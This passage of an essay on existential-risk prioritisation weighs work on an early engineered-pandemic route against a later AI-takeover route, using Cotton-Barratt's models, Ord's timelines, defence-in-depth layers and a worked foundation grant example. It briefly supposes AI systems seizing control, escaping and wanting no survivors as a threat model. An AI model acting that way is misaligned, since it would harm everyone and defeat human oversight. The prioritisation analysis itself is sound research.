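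If AI arrives soon, there is less time for other people to work on safety, so each person's contribution is a larger share of the total. People can also aim their work better, because the systems will resemble the ones they already know. Both points favour working on the early scenario.

Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. Their median answers were that early AI was 0.22 times as likely as later AI, that work on it would be 1.5 times as well aimed, and that the later problem would receive 10 times as much work in total. Multiplying the three gives

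0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3.

So extra work on the early scenario was about three times as valuable, even though the scenario was much less likely.

The calculation leaves out Ord's point about growth because it assumes that work done today doesn't lead to more work later. Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes instead that extra work attracts more people and money in proportion, so a 1% increase in all the work ever done on a problem keeps the total 1% higher from then on. With returns of the kind described above, that lasting increase is worth the same no matter when the answer is needed. The choice between scenarios then depends only on how likely each one is and how much work it has already had, since one more year of work is a bigger percentage of a small total.

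The median guess was that the later problem had already received three times as much work. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives about 0.66, so work on the later scenario was now about one and a half times as valuable as work on the earlier one.

Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models, and concluded that neither scenario was several orders of magnitude more important than the other. He also thought people were probably neglecting the early scenario. He was right to be cautious about the numbers, which came from five to eight people who disagreed widely. The first model gives 0.12 with the lowest guesses and 153 with the highest.

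### The missing factor

These two scenarios are alternatives. Human-level AI first arrives either early or late, so nobody who solves the early problem also has to face the late one. Successive routes are different, because a world that gets past the pandemic in year 2 still has to get past the takeover in year 8.

The appendix to Cotton-Barratt's paper extends the model to any two risks and deals with half of this difference. There, *p* is the absolute chance of facing a risk, not the chance of facing it if the world gets that far. In the example where the pandemic (A) has a 30% chance of ending in catastrophe and the takeover (B) has a 60% chance, *p* is 1 for the pandemic and 0.7 for the takeover, because only 70 worlds in 100 reach year 8. But the appendix doesn't account for what happens after a risk, so preventing a catastrophe counts in full even if another follows.

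If the aim is final survival, the formula needs another factor, *q*, for the chance of getting past everything that comes later:

*v* = *p* × *m* × *q*.

*q* is 1 for work on the takeover, since the example ends there, and 0.4 for work on the pandemic. Leaving *q* out makes work on the pandemic look two and a half times as valuable as it is.

With *q* included, *p* × *q* is the chance of surviving all the other routes, earlier and later, so it doesn't depend on their order. Reducing the takeover risk by one percentage point raises the chance of final survival by 0.7 points, and doing the same for the pandemic raises it by 0.4 points, whichever comes first. Elga and colleagues reached the same result when they left dates out. Dates affect the comparison only through *m*, because they determine how well people can aim their work and how much others will do.

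How much *q* matters depends on whose forecast one uses. On Critch's estimates, only 15 of the 65 worlds that escape early loss of control survive in the end, so *q* is 0.23 for work on that first route. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note on which AI arrival dates people should plan for, gives two authors' more hopeful estimates of the chance that, once humanity has avoided an AI takeover, it also avoids a seizure of power by fewer than 20 people and other global catastrophes over about a century. These imply a *q* between 0.71 and 0.84, which would make work on the first route at least three times as valuable as it is on Critch's estimates.

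Forethought also considers whether the survivors make good use of the future, which depends on the values of those in power and on whether people keep thinking clearly about what matters. With that included, the future after an averted takeover is worth 30% to 50% more if AI research becomes fully automated in 2035 than if this happens in 2027. Cutting takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 one. But Forethought warns that the people who made these estimates might have reached a different ranking on another day. One author's value for 2045 also appears as 0.14, although the probabilities behind it multiply to 0.16. The method of multiplying a reduction in risk by the value of what comes afterwards is much more reliable than these numbers.

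### The same sum with newer numbers

The estimates from 2015 are out of date, so the table repeats the calculation with inputs that are more plausible in 2026. These inputs are illustrative and are not forecasts.

| Factor | Early v. later AI, 2015 medians | Early v. later AI, 2026 | Pandemic v. takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of facing it | 0.22 | 0.25 | 1.43 |
| How well aimed the work is | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
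| How much less work others will do | 10 | 6.2 | 3 |
| Chance of surviving what follows | Left out | Left out | 0.4 |
| Product | 3.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

In the second column of numbers, "early" means within five years and "later" means about ten years after that. The 0.25 comes from a one in five chance of early AI, which is Ord's recent estimate. The 6.2 assumes that the total amount of safety work grows by 20% a year for the ten extra years. That rate is within the 10% to 25% that Forethought gives for the past growth of the effective altruism community.

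The first model still favours the early scenario. The growth model favours the later one more strongly than it did in 2015, if early AI has had more attention since then. If the early scenario has had twice as much past work as the later one, the result is 0.25 × 0.5, or about 0.13. A researcher with a promising technique would do best to aim it at systems that might exist within five years, while somebody who trains researchers or founds institutions would do better to aim further ahead.

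The last column compares two successive routes. Every world faces the pandemic and 70% face the takeover, which gives a factor of 1.43. The six-year gap, with the same growth of 20% a year, gives a factor of 3. The product would be 6.4 without the last factor, so including it removes more than half of the apparent advantage of working on the pandemic. If pandemic defence had already received three times as much work as takeover prevention, the product would be about 0.86 and the rest of the advantage would disappear.

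Automated researchers could make the later problem, AI takeover, much less neglected, but that possibility isn't enough reason for people to leave the problem to them. In the model, the value of today's work depends on the average of 1/*x*, not the average of *x*, where *x* is the factor by which total work on the problem grows. If there is an even chance of a 100-fold increase or no increase, today's work keeps about half of its value, almost all of it from the case where the automated researchers don't arrive in time.

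### The first danger or a later one

One reason to work on the earliest route is that fewer people can help with it. EA Forum's *Timing of existential risk mitigation*, a short encyclopedia entry, points out that only people alive now can act on near-term risks, whereas future people can also work on later ones. There are perhaps 18 months for useful work on the pandemic in year 2, compared with seven years for the takeover, and many of the people who will work on the takeover haven't yet left school.

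Preemption adds another reason, because if the pandemic happens, all the work on the takeover is wasted. In the example, this takes 30% off the value of any work that helps only after year 2.

*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) takes this much further. Sotos argues that many people already have the technical ability to engineer pandemic microbes, and that progress in biology and computing will spread this ability. Much of that progress will come from "savant" software, which is very good at a particular task but not generally intelligent. A superintelligence would at first only add to the danger people already pose, and under his assumptions the added risk falls with the square of the number of people able to collapse civilization. He concludes that reducing the risks from biotechnology and savant software should take priority over reducing those from superintelligence.

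The effect of adding one more person who could end civilization can shrink roughly with the square of the number who already could. If ten people each have a 0.1% chance per year of ending civilization, the average wait for catastrophe is 100 years, and an eleventh person shortens it by about nine years. With a hundred such people, the average wait is ten years, and one more shortens it by only about five weeks, roughly a hundredth as much.

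But an AI system able to take over the world might be far more likely to succeed than any one person with a laboratory, and it might succeed even where good defences had stopped all of them. The calculation also changes once people act on it. If DNA checks and vaccines reduce the hundred dangerous people to ten, the AI system matters ten times as much relative to them as before. Sotos gives a reason to deal with biology first, but it is a weak reason to leave work on superintelligence until afterwards, especially if that work takes years.

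Long lead times are the best reason to work on later routes now. A new research field needs teachers before it can have students, and a treaty may need years of talks about inspection before anyone can sign it. If the takeover is due in year 8 and a project takes seven years, it has to start in year 1, while the pandemic is still the nearer danger. Waiting for the first route to close would use up most of the time for the second.

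Later routes may also be more neglected. Forethought observes that nobody publicly analysed AI-enabled coups or gradual disempowerment in depth until the last few years. Since the value of extra work is inversely proportional to the attention a route already gets, one more researcher adds ten times as much to a route with a tenth of the attention, other things being equal. That can outweigh a good deal of uncertainty about what the researcher should do.

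A later route may also carry more of the remaining risk, as B does in the example, but that would be an equally good reason to work on it if it came first.

The best use of people and money depends on when AI arrives. Forethought suggests that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start now should concentrate on takeover risk in the early scenarios, when too few such people will be available. Money is harder to use quickly because new organisations need time to hire and train staff, so funders should think more about dates around 2035. By then they might also be able to pay for large numbers of human-level AI workers that people can control. Work on improving the future after a takeover has been averted probably has the most effect if AI arrives later still, since humanity is then more likely to have avoided takeover.

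### Planning for many dates

All these comparisons depend on dates, and nobody has reliable ones. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) argues that people should plan for the whole range of plausible dates rather than a single one. He defines transformative AI as systems that are able to take over the world and are already doubling the pace of science. His median date for it is 2038, and his 80% range runs from about three years to about a century away.

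The median is close to 2040, the date in the survey he cited in 2014, although the two forecasts concern somewhat different kinds of AI. The earlier date was 26 years away when he cited it, and the current median is 12 years away.

Ord developed the argument in an interview in July 2026, which Wiblin (2026) published as *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. He compares governments to a town beside a volcano. Some experts think it could erupt within a year, and others think it will take ten years or more. The mayor should plan for both possibilities rather than choose whichever forecast is more convenient. The town needs an evacuation plan because an eruption next year would leave no time to build earthworks. It should also start on the earthworks, because it may have ten years and they would protect the houses as well as the people.

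Ord thinks governments give too little attention to the chance that AI arrives soon. People who already work on AI risk may make the opposite mistake and refuse any project that won't produce results almost at once. He estimates that the chance of AI coming too soon might cut the value of a five-year project by a fifth, or even by half. That is a modest loss if the project would otherwise do ten times as much good as the alternatives.

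Early routes to catastrophe reduce a long project's value further. If a five-year project keeps 80% of its value after allowing for early AI, and a pandemic in year 2 has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe first, 56% of its value is left. The project would still be an easy choice if it had ten times the impact of the alternative, but not if it had only 1.5 times.

He also argues that a community should have someone preparing for each plausible date, but that individuals can specialise. Someone who could influence a decision next month should do that, and someone with a rare chance to rise through a government department over ten years shouldn't give it up because AI might come sooner.

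Ord believes the fear of wasting years on a project that events overtake leads people to avoid long projects, because they choose the plan they would regret least over the one that does the most good in expectation. In 2015, Cotton-Barratt expected a similar fear to have the opposite effect, leaving too few people preparing for early AI. If early AI had only a 1% chance of happening, anyone who spent 20 years preparing for it would almost certainly look foolish afterwards. Both could be right about their own time, since working on early AI has become much more respectable.

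A reader who agreed with Ord about the uncertainty still thought most people should focus on short timelines. The reader argued that AI is more dangerous if it comes early, and that work on early AI is usually also useful later, while work designed for the distant future rarely helps much if AI comes soon. The reader also gave a 50% chance that AI research would be fully automated within five years, a much earlier forecast than Ord's.

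The disagreement about usefulness matters more. A method for monitoring today's AI agents might still help in 2035, at least as a starting point, but a plan for influencing the companies that lead in 2026 might not, because other companies or governments could be leading by then. Ord expects longer timelines to bring different leaders, and perhaps high unemployment that makes slowing AI a popular policy. Work that depends on current politics will therefore lose more of its usefulness than work on the systems themselves.

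### Four kinds of work

Closing an early route has a strict deadline. DNA checks, for example, have to be working before the pandemic route passes its point of no return, because they are useless afterwards. But they can work even if no one understands the takeover problem or knows when it will arise. They do more for final survival if the next route is far enough away that people have time to make it safer.

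Researchers have more time to prepare for a late route, but their work is more likely to be wasted, because something else may happen first or the systems they eventually face may not resemble the ones they studied. Faster AI research would also shorten the time available, which would hurt slow projects most.

Under the waiting rule, the value of a general delay depends on how the background hazard compares with the speed of safety progress. The choice between projects depends on whether the early routes to catastrophe are already possible. A delay before then gives people time to prepare for all of them. Once those routes are possible, a slowdown that holds back only new models comes too late to block them and lengthens people's exposure to them.

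The remaining kind of work addresses several routes at once. Stronger security at AI companies makes it harder for a terrorist to steal a model, for an official to alter one secretly, and for a model to escape. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg recommend measures that reduce whole classes of risk. They also recommend work on conditions that wouldn't cause extinction directly but would weaken every defence against it, such as bad global governance.

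Defences against extinction can be divided into three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience lets some people survive and rebuild if it does. Extinction requires all three to fail. If prevention fails 80% of the time, response then fails 75% of the time, and resilience then fails 50% of the time, the chance of extinction is 30%. Halving any one of these failure rates halves the total to 15%. The EA Forum's *Defense in depth* makes this point in general terms.

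A disaster has to get through every layer of defense, so its probability is the product of the layers' chances of failure, and halving any one of those chances halves it. With successive routes, humanity has to get past every route, so the chances of surviving each one are multiplied instead. In the example, halving A's risk raises final survival from 28% to 34%, while halving B's raises it to 49%. A funder can reasonably choose the cheapest layer to improve, but shouldn't assume that halving one route's risk is as good as halving another's.

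The layers also have different deadlines. Prevention has to come before the attack, but some response and resilience work, such as expanding vaccine production or moving food to isolated communities, can continue after it. If a route is only months away, that work may be most of what there is time for. Stored food would be much less use against AI systems that controlled the world and didn't want survivors, so resilience is mainly a defence against pandemics and wars. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues usually favour splitting a budget between all three layers, but a funder worried mostly about takeover has good reason to put more into prevention.

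| Kind of work | Timing facts in its favour | Timing facts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Closing an early route | The route will soon be live, the measure works quickly, and the next route is years away | The next route follows closely and is very likely to succeed |
| Preparing for a late route | The work takes years, there is a long gap before the route becomes live, and few others have started | An early route is likely to come first, or faster AI research is shortening the gap |
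| Delaying all routes | No route is live yet, and safety work is reducing the later risk faster than the background hazard adds to it | An early route is already live, or the delay would start too late |
| Acting on several routes | Nobody knows the order, or the gaps are short | One route is clearly first, and a cheap specific measure would close it |

### One grant, two orders

A foundation can afford one of four grants. The chances of catastrophe are again 30% for the pandemic and 60% for the takeover, and these figures already include the effect of everyone else's work. All the effects below are invented.

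The first grant pays for DNA checks, which would be ready in a year and cut the pandemic risk to 10%. The second pays for takeover research, which would produce nothing for three years but would cut the takeover risk to 45% by year 8. The third pays for a campaign that would win a one-year slowdown after three years. If the takeover hadn't happened by then, researchers would use the extra year to cut the takeover risk to 54%. The fourth pays AI companies to secure their models and monitor their use, which would take 18 months and cut the pandemic risk to 20% and the takeover risk to 54%.

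The foundation doesn't know which route comes first. The table gives the chance of final survival for each order, with the first route due in year 2 and the second in year 8.

| Grant | Pandemic first | Takeover first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 28% |
| DNA checks | 36% | 36% |
| Takeover research | 38.5% | 28% |
| Slowdown campaign | 32.2% | 28% |
| Security and monitoring | 36.8% | 36.8% |

Research on the takeover needs three years, so it can help only with a takeover at least that far away. It is the best grant if the pandemic comes first, but it is useless if the takeover does, and then even the DNA checks do better. This reverses the simple advice to work on whatever is coming soonest.

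Takeover research gains 10.5 points if the pandemic comes first but nothing if the takeover does, while security and monitoring gain 8.8 points in either order. The foundation should choose research only if it is at least 84% confident that the pandemic comes first. Few people could claim that much confidence on present evidence, because faster AI research might make the takeover happen much earlier.

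The DNA checks also gain the same 8 points in both orders, but the table overstates their value when the takeover comes first. The pandemic would then be eight years away, and a government might well pay for the checks before then. In that case the foundation would have paid for something that was going to happen anyway.

A foundation that cares only about people alive today may choose differently. By the earlier figures, each living person gains 40 years if a world is rescued in year 2 and then survives, and six years if it is rescued but later ends. Saving a world from a catastrophe in year 8 gains each person 34 years. When the pandemic comes first, the checks rescue 20 worlds in 100, of which 8 survive and 12 end in year 8, for a total of 392 years per person across the 100 worlds. The research saves 10.5 worlds in year 8, for 357 years. The checks come out slightly ahead, but only because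 of the six-year deferrals.

If a second foundation has the same budget, one can fund the checks and the other the research. When the pandemic comes first, the two grants together raise final survival by 21.5 points, to 49.5%. This is three points more than the sum of their separate gains, because some worlds survive only with both grants. When the takeover comes first, the research still arrives too late, so the two grants achieve no more than the checks alone.
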